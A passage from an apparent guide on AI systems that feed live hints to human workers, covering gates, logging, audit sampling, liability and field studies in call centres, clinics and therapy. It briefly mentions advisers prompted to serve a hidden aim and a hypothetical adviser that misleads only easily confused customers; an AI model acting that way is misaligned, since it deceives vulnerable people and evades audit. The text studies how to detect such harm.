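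The second model needs the conversation as well as the hint. "Mention that the offer ends today" may be useful to a customer who has been comparing prices for a week, and harmful to one who has just asked what a contract is. The second model should also come from a different developer if possible, since two versions of the same model may miss the same problems.

Most of the hints a second model blocks may be harmless. Suppose 1% of 10,000 hints are harmful, and the model blocks 80% of these and 2% of the rest. It blocks 80 harmful hints and 198 harmless ones, and lets 20 harmful ones through. Agents who lose good hints will want the check switched off, so the operator should test samples of both the blocked hints and those that reached the agent.

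*A human supervisor* can't approve every hint in a normal conversation. Approval would add two seconds to each hint, more than doubling the delay, and a person who has to approve hundreds of hints an hour will soon approve them without much thought. Supervisors are more useful when they follow a few risky conversations, such as a trainee's first calls, and step in when something goes wrong. If the agent has already said something wrong, they can still correct it before the customer signs.

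*A stop button* should be available to the advised person and the supervisor, and the counterpart should be able to ask either of them to press it once she knows about the adviser. Pressing it should stop both the hints and the listening. The employer also has to make the button safe to use, because an agent who expects to explain every stop to her manager will leave the adviser running.

### What to put in the log

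Later checks depend on what the operator recorded. In the writing experiment, Jakesch and colleagues logged the text that people wrote, the text that the model suggested, the suggestions that people accepted, and how long they paused. A live adviser needs a similar record for each hint. The following entry is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Heard | Customer: "So I can leave whenever I like?" |
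| Suggested | "Yes, cancel anytime" (2:02:11 pm) |
| Said | "Yes, you can cancel anytime." (2:02:12 pm) |
| Model version | Hint writer 4.2, gate 3.1 |
| Settings | Sales instructions, version 17; gate threshold 0.60; second model on, hint passed |
| Information used | Product page for the monthly plan, 3 March edition |

The plan in this example has a 12-month minimum term. A reviewer can see from the entry that the adviser used the page for a different plan, and that the seller repeated the error a second later. If the log held only the suggestion, a reviewer couldn't tell whether it was wrong or whether it reached the customer. The version of the instructions matters because Sabour's team changed their assistant's behavior by changing its prompt, so an auditor needs to read the instructions to tell whether an error was random or served a hidden aim.

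Speech has no equivalent of the key that people pressed to accept a suggestion, so the software has to infer whether the person used a hint by comparing it with what she says next. It will sometimes be wrong, especially when she paraphrases. The log should therefore keep her words as well as the "accepted" mark. It should also include hints that she ignored and hints that the second model blocked.

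Such a log contains a lot about the counterpart, who must agree separately to its storage if the operator relies on consent. The operator can drop the audio, remove names and account numbers, and keep only the half-minute before each hint. But a short extract may leave out the moment ten minutes earlier when the customer first seemed confused. As a compromise, the operator can keep complete transcripts for a small random share of calls and short extracts for the rest, and delete both once the period for complaints has passed. If someone complains, the operator keeps the record of that call until it has dealt with the complaint.

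The log is also a detailed record of the worker. A manager could use it to rank agents by how often they follow hints, and agents would soon follow wrong hints to protect their ranking. That would remove the independent judgement the employer relies on to catch errors. The auditors should work for someone other than the sales manager and see a code in place of each agent's name. Managers should get totals for the team. The employer can allow auditors to identify an agent when they find signs of deliberate deception, but it should write that rule down and discuss it with staff before recording starts.

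### How many hints to check

Reviewers can't read every hint, so they need to know what a sample can show. Let *p* be the share of all hints that are harmful and *n* the number of hints they check. The chance that they find no harmful hint is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of hints are harmful, the chance of a clean sample of 299 is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A clean sample of that size therefore supports a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A lower limit needs a much larger sample:

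| Rate to rule out | Clean hints needed | Time at two minutes a hint |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean hints. The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that the rate is below 1%.

Even with a limit of 1%, a call centre that gives 20,000 hints a day could pass this audit while nearly 200 of them were harmful. If reviewers find one harmful hint among the 299, the limit rises to about 1.6%. To allow for one and still support a rate below 1%, they would have to plan a sample of 473 from the start. If they instead kept checking more hints until the result looked acceptable, the stated confidence would be false.

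The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The auditors draw hints at random from a complete log. If the adviser's logging fails during busy periods, they can't conclude anything about those periods.
- The model and settings stay the same. A clean sample from March doesn't cover a model that the developer installed in April.
- Reviewers recognise every harmful hint. If they recognise only 80%, they need 373 clean hints to rule out a rate of 1%.
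- The auditors draw each hint separately. Reading 20 whole calls with 15 hints each gives 300 hints, but a customer who gets one misleading hint is likely to get more.

When a sample consists of whole calls, statisticians divide the number of hints by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of hints per call and *r* measures how alike the hints within a call are. With 15 hints per call and an *r* of 0.3, the divisor is 5.2, so 300 hints provide only about as much information as 58 independent ones. They would rule out a rate of about 5%, not 1%.

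Even a random sample can miss harm that falls on a small group. Suppose an adviser behaves like the model in the Williams experiment. It misleads only the 2% of customers who are easily confused, and only in 10% of its hints about them. If every call produces the same number of hints, 0.2% of all hints are harmful, and a random sample of 299 hints has a 55% chance of containing no harmful ones. The auditors would need 1,497 random hints to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. If they could sample only from calls with easily confused customers, they would need 29.

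Auditors don't have a list of these customers, but they can look for the cues an adviser might use. They can sample separately from calls where the customer asked for the same explanation twice, cancelled within days, or bought right after a hint. A clean sample of 59 calls from each group would rule out a rate of 5% in that group. Harm can also cluster in time, such as when a wrong price stays in the system for one afternoon, so auditors should take an extra sample after each update. They should report these targeted samples separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort the overall rate.

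### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints can reveal harm that sampling misses, but customers can't complain about an AI adviser they don't know exists. They will say instead that the seller lied or pressured them. Complaint staff should check the log whenever customers say they were misled, whether or not they mention AI. A low number of complaints about the adviser is poor evidence that it is safe, especially if its use is covert.

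People who receive the advice also need a quick way to report bad hints, including those they rejected. An agent who sees the hint "Yes, cancel anytime" and instead gives the correct notice period protects that customer, but a less experienced colleague may later get the same hint and repeat it. A button that marks the hint for review would let the agent report it in a second. Employers shouldn't count these reports against the agent, or treat a large number of them as a sign that a team is failing.

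When a reviewer confirms a harmful hint, the operator should open an incident report and take these steps:

1. Block hints on that topic, or switch the adviser off if nobody knows how far the problem extends.
2. Save the log entries, the model version and the instructions before anyone changes them.
3. Search the log for the same hint and for similar ones, and list the people who may have acted on them.
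4. Tell those people what was wrong and correct the result, for example by cancelling a contract without a fee.
5. Send the developer an account without customers' personal details, and ask whether other operators use the same version.
6. Add the case to the tests that the adviser must pass before the operator switches it back on.

The search in step 3 can turn one complaint into a much larger case. If the wrong notice period came from a product page the adviser used for six weeks, the operator may owe a correction to hundreds of customers, most of whom still believe they can leave whenever they like.

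## Deciding who answers for an advised action

An operator that discovers its AI's hints have given the wrong notice period for six weeks owes its customers a correction, even if nobody was careless. This duty to repair is separate from moral blame, which depends on what people knew and could have done, and from legal liability, which sometimes depends on neither. People who did nothing wrong often also have a duty to explain what happened. The agent who received the hint can describe what she saw and said, but only the developer can find out why the model produced it.

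Mixing up compensation and blame makes mistakes harder to repair. An agent who expects to lose her job for repeating a wrong hint has a reason to keep quiet, and if she does, the customer goes on relying on the wrong information. The operator should therefore promise the refund first and decide who was at fault afterwards.

### The person who speaks

The usual starting point is that whoever says a sentence is responsible for it. The speaker is the last person who can stop a false statement, and she is the one the counterpart trusted. Without this rule, anyone could excuse a lie by saying an app suggested it. American judges already apply the rule to lawyers. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) mentions fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for lawyers who relied on AI tools.

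Those lawyers could have checked their documents before filing them. The rule is fair only if the speaker knew enough to judge the sentence, controlled whether she said it, and had a fair chance to refuse. Live advice makes each condition harder to meet.

An agent usually knows that her adviser is sometimes wrong, but not when, so she is responsible for checking where she can and for little more. Time pressure and automation bias limit her control over any single sentence, and her employer's rules and targets largely determine whether she can refuse a hint.

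Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car, but he is to blame if he set off exhausted. Similarly, an agent who secretly installs an adviser has plenty of time to consider the risk before her first call, as do the employer who buys one for the whole call centre and the developer who releases it.

### Whom people blame

The person closest to an action often gets the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human who had little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

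One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the staff inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline, although managers had kept the plant running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

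Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. These cases illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is. A call-centre agent with a covert adviser fits the pattern well, because the customer knows only the agent's name and can't blame a system she doesn't know about.

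In conversation, though, some of the blame can shift to the AI. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had students message a partner and try to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner was secretly working for the researchers and in some chats refused to agree. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google's Allo, which offered them AI-written replies to tap. When the chat failed, students using WhatsApp gave the partner 83.5% of the responsibility and those using Allo gave the partner 64.0%, while the share they gave themselves hardly differed.

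The students partly excused the partner, even though the partner never used an AI reply. But only the Allo group could assign a share of the blame to the AI, and giving people a third party to blame may itself reduce how much they blame the others. The samples were also small, with 24 failed chats for each app. A few students seem to have blamed the AI heavily, since its average share falls from about 16% to 7.5% once the most extreme answers are removed.

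Leib and colleagues ran an experiment with real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points for themselves, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. Then 633 evaluators, who knew which kind of advice each decision-maker had received, could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker for the choice. Each point they spent took three points from the decision-maker.

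| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| An AI recommended the selfish choice | 4.33 |
| A person recommended the selfish choice | 4.35 |
| An AI recommended sharing | 6.03 |
| A person recommended sharing | 6.21 |

Bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from an AI or a person. But evaluators considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed advice from an AI than when they had followed advice from a person.

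*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants imagined a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and didn't know which member had caused it. They rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as that human. The explanation that best fit the data was that participants saw the AI as less autonomous. The researchers didn't preregister the studies, and the AI was a teammate rather than an adviser.

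People also blame whoever carries out the act. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a human told an AI to make money or an AI told a human to, and the one given the instruction decided on its own to hack banks. In both cases, participants blamed the hacker more than the one who gave the instruction.

These results are compatible because they make different comparisons. Having an adviser can reduce the blame a person receives, but people seem to assign less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. A customer who learns that a screen suggested the agent's words may therefore excuse her a little, though perhaps less than if a supervisor had whispered them. A customer who never learns about the adviser won't make this allowance. None of these experiments tested spoken hints, so the size of the effect in a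 live call is unknown.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think AI can leave nobody to blame, a problem Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap in 2004. A learning system follows rules that nobody wrote, so its developer can't predict a particular output, and the person using it can't explain or correct that output in time. If blame requires knowledge and control, neither seems to deserve it. The same argument could apply to live advice, since the agent had two seconds to act, the employer had never seen the hint, and the developer had never heard of the customer.

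The best reply is that people can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance. Suppose an insurer's adviser answers 500 coverage questions a day and tests show that 2% of its answers are wrong. Nobody can predict which customers will get wrong answers, but the insurer and the developer know that about ten a day will. They also have the time and means to reduce that number, while the agent does not. If they leave the adviser on because it saves money, others can fairly judge that choice.

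This reply doesn't fully close the gap. An operator might test carefully, block the risky topics and still mislead someone through an error that no reasonable test would have found. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, but society can still decide in advance who pays, as it does with other accidents. The organisation that profits from the adviser is better able to bear the cost than the customer.

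Having too many people who could be held responsible may be a more common problem than having too few. Nyilasy and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kiener that calls this "responsibility abundance." In their opening example of a discriminatory lending team, the loan officer says she followed the workflow, the software vendor says its model only made a recommendation, and the compliance unit can't find a single decisive act. An operator can prevent this confusion by deciding beforehand who does what.

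### Legal routes to compensation

The details vary by country, but a counterpart who loses out because of a wrong hint usually has these options:

| Route | Who pays | What the counterpart has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability for staff | Employer | An employee committed a legal wrong in the course of her work | Independent contractors often fall outside it |
| Professional negligence | The professional, or her employer or insurer | Care below a competent colleague's standard caused the harm | Few settled standards exist for using live hints |
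| Misrepresentation | The speaker, and usually her employer | A false statement led her to act and lose money | She needs evidence of what the agent said |
| Product liability | Developer | A defective product caused harm of a kind the law covers | The rules often exclude purely financial loss |

Employer's liability suits a call centre best. The employer can be liable without being at fault, so the customer doesn't need to learn how the AI adviser works or even that it exists. If the company has outsourced its calls, she may have to argue instead that the contractor was speaking on the company's behalf.

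Professional negligence depends on what a competent colleague would have done, and advice from an AI doesn't lower that standard. A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected doctors to remain at fault because they are "supposed to be overseeing" the system. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed. When an AI had recommended the standard dose, American laypeople rated doctors who followed it 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and doctors who rejected it 4.74, while German physicians rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, doctors who followed it and doctors who rejected it scored about the same. A professional who departs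 from both standard care and the AI's advice is therefore in the weakest position.

Liability for misrepresentation rarely depends on who composed the statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That defence is even weaker for a company whose employee repeats an AI system's wrong advice aloud.

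Fraud is harder to prove, because the person who speaks may honestly believe the hint. In the English case *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), a property agent made a false statement that he believed. The owner knew the truth but did not know the agent would make the statement, and the Court of Appeal refused to combine the agent's statement with the owner's knowledge to establish fraud. The same problem could arise with live AI advice if an agent repeats a false hint that he believes, while a manager knows that the system makes such errors. A customer who only wants her money back can usually base her claim on carelessness instead.

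### The EU's new product liability rules

An injured person could hold the developer directly responsible under product liability law, which the EU is changing. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to show that the developer was careless.

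EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June, ten had published drafts and only Hungary had adopted its law, according to the law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. On 4 December, Ireland had still not published a draft, though the responsible department had indicated it would meet the deadline (the law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day warns that a substantial update could bring them under the new ones.

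The new rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and lost or corrupted personal data. Purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, so the rules won't help a customer who only loses money on a wrong hint.

It is also unclear whether a hint counts as part of the product, because the directive excludes information. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, a reader had followed printed advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a live hint is information too. But the new directive also keeps a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a product designed so that it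 can develop unexpected behaviour. That rule seems to fit better, since the software itself produces the hint during the conversation. No court appears to have decided this question.

Suppose an adviser tells a home carer to give the wrong dose and the patient falls ill. If the directive applies, the patient could claim from the developer without proving carelessness, and a notice that "hints may be wrong" wouldn't make a defective adviser safe. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the developer refused. The operator might also be liable. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* notes that a business can count as the manufacturer if it significantly modifies a product outside the original maker's control, including by reconfiguring it. An employer that rewrites the adviser's instructions should take legal advice on whether this counts as a significant modification.

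In the second half of 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate law on AI liability, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Claims for financial loss therefore still depend on each EU country's rules on contract and fault. In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI systems as products.

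### What regulators decided about DoNotPay

DoNotPay, an American company that sold a "robot lawyer," planned to test live AI advice in court. In January 2023 its chief executive, Joshua Browder, announced that a defendant would contest a speeding ticket the following month by repeating what the company's AI told them through an earpiece. He dropped the plan within weeks, before any judge had ruled on it, saying that state bar officials had warned him he could go to jail.

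The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, later acted against the company over its advertising, alleging that DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. An order finalized in February 2025 required the company to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer.

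The order was a settlement, so no court examined the FTC's allegations. It protects buyers against exaggerated claims about the quality of advice. It doesn't decide whether whispering advice to a defendant amounts to practising law without a licence, whether the defendant must tell the judge, or who is liable if bad advice loses the case. Developers can infer that they need evidence for what they advertise, but operators can't treat the order as permitting or banning live advice.

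### A $4,000 mistake

Suppose a woman calls her health insurer to ask whether her plan covers a knee treatment. An AI adviser displays "Yes, your plan covers that" on the agent's screen, and the agent tells her so. The plan stopped covering the treatment in January, but the adviser used last year's document. The woman has the treatment, the insurer rejects her claim, and she pays $4,000. The agent was allowed to reject the adviser's suggestions but saw no warning about this one.

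| | What they knew | What they controlled | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Hints are sometimes wrong | Whether to say the sentence, with two seconds to decide | A shorter call |
| Employer | The plan had changed in January | The documents, the permitted topics and the call targets | Cheaper calls |
| Developer | In tests, the adviser had confused old and new plans | The model and whether it showed a plan's date | A subscription fee |

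The employer deserves most of the blame, because it knew about the change and could have replaced the document when no customer was waiting. The developer shares the blame if it withheld the test results. The agent made a mistake, but the employer and developer had made that mistake likely. She owes an honest account of the call and perhaps an apology, but she does not owe the money.

The woman's legal claim depends on what she would have done with the right answer. If she would have chosen a covered treatment that cost her $500, the false statement cost her $3,500. If she would have had the same treatment, a court might award nothing. Many American courts also refuse to extend coverage because of an agent's mistake, and if she has the plan through her job, federal law on employee benefits may block a state-law claim. The insurer should still repay the full $4,000, because it told her that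 the plan covered the treatment and she should not have to spend time arguing over the difference when the mistake was not hers. It can then seek a contribution from the developer under their contract.

If the employer requires agents to read out every hint, the agent loses her chance to refuse, so nearly all of her blame passes to the employer, which is then at fault for the rule as well as the document. She would still be to blame if she knew the answer was false, because an instruction to follow hints doesn't excuse a deliberate lie. The customer's refund stays the same.

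In another version, the agent is free to reject hints, but she reads out one marked with an amber light and the words "check plan year." Her blame increases, as it did for people in the Leib experiment who ignored advice to share. How much it increases depends on how common the warnings are and whether she has time to check them. If one hint in fifty turns amber and she had time to open the plan, she was careless. If half of all hints turn amber and her bonus depends on short calls, the employer has taught her to ignore the light. Either way, the employer pays the customer, who never saw the warning.

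Responsibility shifts most if the agent used her own adviser and kept it secret. She is then both the operator and the advised person, and she had time to consider the risk before the call. She also sent a customer's health information to a company that the insurer had never checked. The insurer may discipline her and, where employment law allows, recover some of the money from her. It will probably still have to pay the customer, because answering coverage questions is the agent's job. The developer may owe very little, since standard terms often limit liability to a year's fees, which is $240 for a $20-a-month subscription. The insurer shares the blame if its managers knew that agents were buying their own advisers because the official manual was unusable, and let the practice continue.

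### A written allocation of duties

An operator can settle most of this before the first call. The text below would suit the insurer. A private agreement can't remove a customer's legal rights. A small operator may also struggle to get the developer to accept the third clause. If the developer refuses, the operator should decide which topics to allow on the assumption that it will bear the whole cost of a wrong hint.

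1. **The company** answers to customers for everything its agents say at work. It repays a loss caused by a wrong answer within 30 days, and the customer doesn't have to show whose mistake it was.
2. **The head of customer service** decides which topics the adviser may cover, approves its instructions and documents, and removes a document on the day it goes out of date. She can switch the adviser off without asking the sales department.
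3. **The developer** discloses known error patterns before the company starts using the adviser, and reports new ones within two working days. It helps to explain each incident and pays an agreed share of refunds when its model or an unannounced update caused the error.
4. **Agents** may reject any hint and may pause a call to check. They don't repeat a hint that they believe to be false, they report wrong hints, and they don't use an adviser that the company hasn't approved.
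5. **Team managers** don't set targets that penalise checking. They don't discipline an agent, or take money from her, for repeating a wrong hint in good faith. Deliberate deception and secret advisers remain disciplinary matters.
6. **The complaints manager** sends the customer a written explanation within 14 days. It states what the agent said, that software suggested it, why it was wrong and what the company has changed.
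7. **A reviewer outside sales and customer service** decides disputes about who was at fault. The refund doesn't wait for that decision.

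## Setting rules for service work, care, tutoring and coaching

The insurer's written duties determine who pays for a wrong hint, but an operator also has to decide where to use live advice and on what terms. Someone who calls a helpline, visits a clinic or meets a tutor mostly wants help with a problem, so an adviser that improves the help can benefit both sides. Researchers have tested such advisers with thousands of workers in customer service, clinics and tutoring. They mostly measured whether the advice worked, and looked much less at what the callers, patients and students knew about it.

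### Customer service

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in a journal in 2025), followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Most were in the Philippines. From late 2020, the company gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on GPT-3. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to internal documents, which only the agent could see. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents, so it may have passed some of their habits on to the others.

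Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour with the assistant. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Managers decided who got access and when, so the main result doesn't come from a randomised trial. However, a pilot that randomly assigned access among about 50 workers produced similar gains.

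Customers also treated the agents better. A language model scored the tone of their messages from −1 to 1, and the average rose by 0.18. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. The paper doesn't report whether the company told customers about the assistant, so it's unclear whether they would still be friendlier if they knew about it. An operator could test this by disclosing the assistant in a random half of its chats.

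Fewer requests for a manager are an improvement if agents solved more problems, but not if smoother wording persuaded customers to drop valid complaints. The share of chats that agents resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, that measured more directly whether customers' problems went away. The agents handled returns, refunds and similar requests by chat, and at the start of a chat the AI assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access finished chats faster and received better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as other customers to come back with the same problem within three days. Their customers also wrote shorter messages,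 uploaded fewer pictures and more often just agreed, which may have saved them effort or given them less chance to explain what was wrong. Two of the six researchers work for Alibaba, although the finding on repeat contacts does not favour the company.

The best agents did worse with the assistant in both studies. At the software company, their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. At Alibaba, the top fifth received lower ratings and more of their customers came back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that good agents may have accepted an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. That explanation fits Alibaba less well, because its best agents used the suggestions less than others. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how those agents handle several chats at once, since they spent longer away from each customer and answered more slowly.

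When the software company's assistant broke down, agents who had used it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first had it. The advantage was small after one month of use and larger after three. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely gained the most, and those who often ignored them gained nothing. This suggests that agents learned from the assistant, which somewhat eases the worry about loss of skill raised by the Polish colonoscopy study. But breakdowns were rare, the estimates are rough, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether the answers were right.

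A company can reasonably allow live advice in customer service if it tells customers at the start, lets them refuse without losing their place in the queue, and keeps the suggestions optional. It should judge the AI adviser by repeat contacts and cancellations as well as ratings, and let experienced agents work without it. Help with phrasing alone needs fewer of these precautions. The assistant made agents' English more idiomatic, especially in the Philippines, and customers have no right to be ruder to an agent whose phrasing sounds less American.

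### Meetings

A private reminder to let others speak seems like one of the more harmless kinds of live advice, but the closest recent study tested feedback given between meetings rather than during them. For *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Emily. After a meeting, Emily privately asks each person what the others could do better, and anonymously passes on only the comments they approve. Before the next meeting, it helps each recipient choose a goal and recall a time when they fell short of it. The goal stays on the recipient's screen during the meeting, but Emily sends nothing further.

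The feedback was therefore private but not live. It was also not covert, because everyone had agreed to take part and had the same chatbot.

Twenty-eight people in seven groups did one task without the feedback and then another with it. They rated the second meeting higher on four of five measures of quality, including discussion and teamwork. According to the paper's abstract, speaking times became more balanced, but the change was not significant in either of the two statistical tests. Because every group had the feedback second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

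In a trial of Emily with ten people at a consulting firm, meeting quality did not measurably improve. Most of them declined to send feedback and used the tool to reflect on their own behaviour. Most of the firm's meetings had only two people, often a manager and someone more junior, so making feedback anonymous would have done little to hide who sent it. Junior staff saw more value in the tool than senior staff did, because they find it harder to criticise people above them.

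A live version would need its own test, because a prompt to stop talking could arrive just as someone reaches an important point. It would also have to time everyone's speech to tell one person that she has spoken for too long. A team could allow such prompts if all its members know that the software times them, anyone can use it, and each person sees only their own figures. Managers shouldn't receive individual figures. If the tool starts suggesting what to say, the team should decide again whether to allow it.

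### Clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised practice. In 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. Each time the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, the tool returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can open or ignore, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge. The officer can then change the decision or keep it.

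*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used it.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
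| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant, and only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

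OpenAI made the model, funded the study, chose the physicians and helped to analyse the results. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and another ten worked for Penda. The physicians didn't know who had used the tool, which limits bias, but they saw only the notes. The tool prompted officers to write longer notes, and a fuller note can make care look better even if the patient received the same treatment.

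*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger check at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan before they saw the AI system's comments. Physicians on site examined and treated the same patients, and assessed the plans without knowing which ones the AI system had influenced. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions. An operator that wants to know whether advice improves care, and not just paperwork, should copy this design where it can.

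Penda's tool has since had a larger test of patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. According to a summary by epocrates, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Independent reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool, and found more than 90% of 1,000 serious alerts safe and appropriate.

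The trial doesn't rule out a benefit to a few patients. At these rates, treatment failed for only about 100 people in each group, so helping a handful of them would barely change the average. Njeri, a clinician quoted by Michigan Public (2026), said the tool prompted her to refer a child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. Without the tool, she said, "That child would have just gone home." One case can't establish how often this happens, but a clinic might keep using the tool because of cases like this, even if average outcomes don't change.

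Patients seem to have known little about the tool. In the 2025 study, they signed Penda's general form, which allows research on their data without their names, and the ethics committee did not require a separate form. In the later trial, the tool was never visible to patients, according to epocrates. The advice was covert unless an officer mentioned it, although nobody seems to have meant to deceive anyone.

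Disclosure could make the tool work better. Penda first considered checking the notes only when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to take back. Penda solved this by moving the check earlier. An officer whose patient knows about the tool can also say, "The software has flagged something, so let me look at this again," without seeming to change her mind for no reason.

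A clinic should put up a notice and have the officer say something like "Software checks my notes for mistakes, and I make the decisions." A patient who refuses the check should be told that it sometimes catches errors, but should still be able to see the officer. The clinic also needs to allow more time, since the median visit in the 2025 study took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

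### Therapy and peer support

When people want to be listened to, better wording is a weaker argument for giving their helpers live AI advice. In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, announced that the service had used GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies, which human helpers could send, edit or discard. Morris said that people rated these messages higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times fell by half. He also said that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, and Koko withdrew the feature.

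Critics accused Koko of experimenting on people in distress without their informed consent. Morris replied that the feature was optional and that everyone had known about it while it was running. His evidence that the feature worked less well after disclosure is anecdotal, because it comes from social media posts rather than a published trial. It is consistent with studies in which an apology or a thank-you seemed much less warm when it carried an AI label.

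The first widely reported case of AI advising a therapist live appeared in the press in September 2025. During a video session, a therapist accidentally shared his screen with a client in Los Angeles, who saw him typing the client's words into ChatGPT and picking questions from its answers. The client began reading the suggestions himself and giving replies that matched them, which the therapist took for progress.

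The therapist was reading and typing when he appeared to be listening, and he sent his client's words to an outside company without asking. A client could object to both, even if the advice was sensible and the client would have accepted ChatGPT's questions.

In its 2025 guidance, the American Psychological Association tells psychologists to be open about the AI tools they use and to get informed consent. The American Counseling Association advises against relying on AI to diagnose clients. Neither association's advice fully covers AI suggestions during a session, which Illinois law may prohibit even with consent.

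Therapists should not use AI that suggests what to say during a session, because the client is relying on the therapist's attention and reading suggestions takes some of it away. Software that handles appointments or drafts notes afterwards raises fewer problems if the client has agreed in writing. Peer supporters could use suggested replies when the person asking for help has openly chosen this and can still reach someone who writes without AI. A crisis line also needs a fast way to reach a trained person, and it can use software to flag danger without letting the software write words of sympathy.

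### Tutoring and coaching

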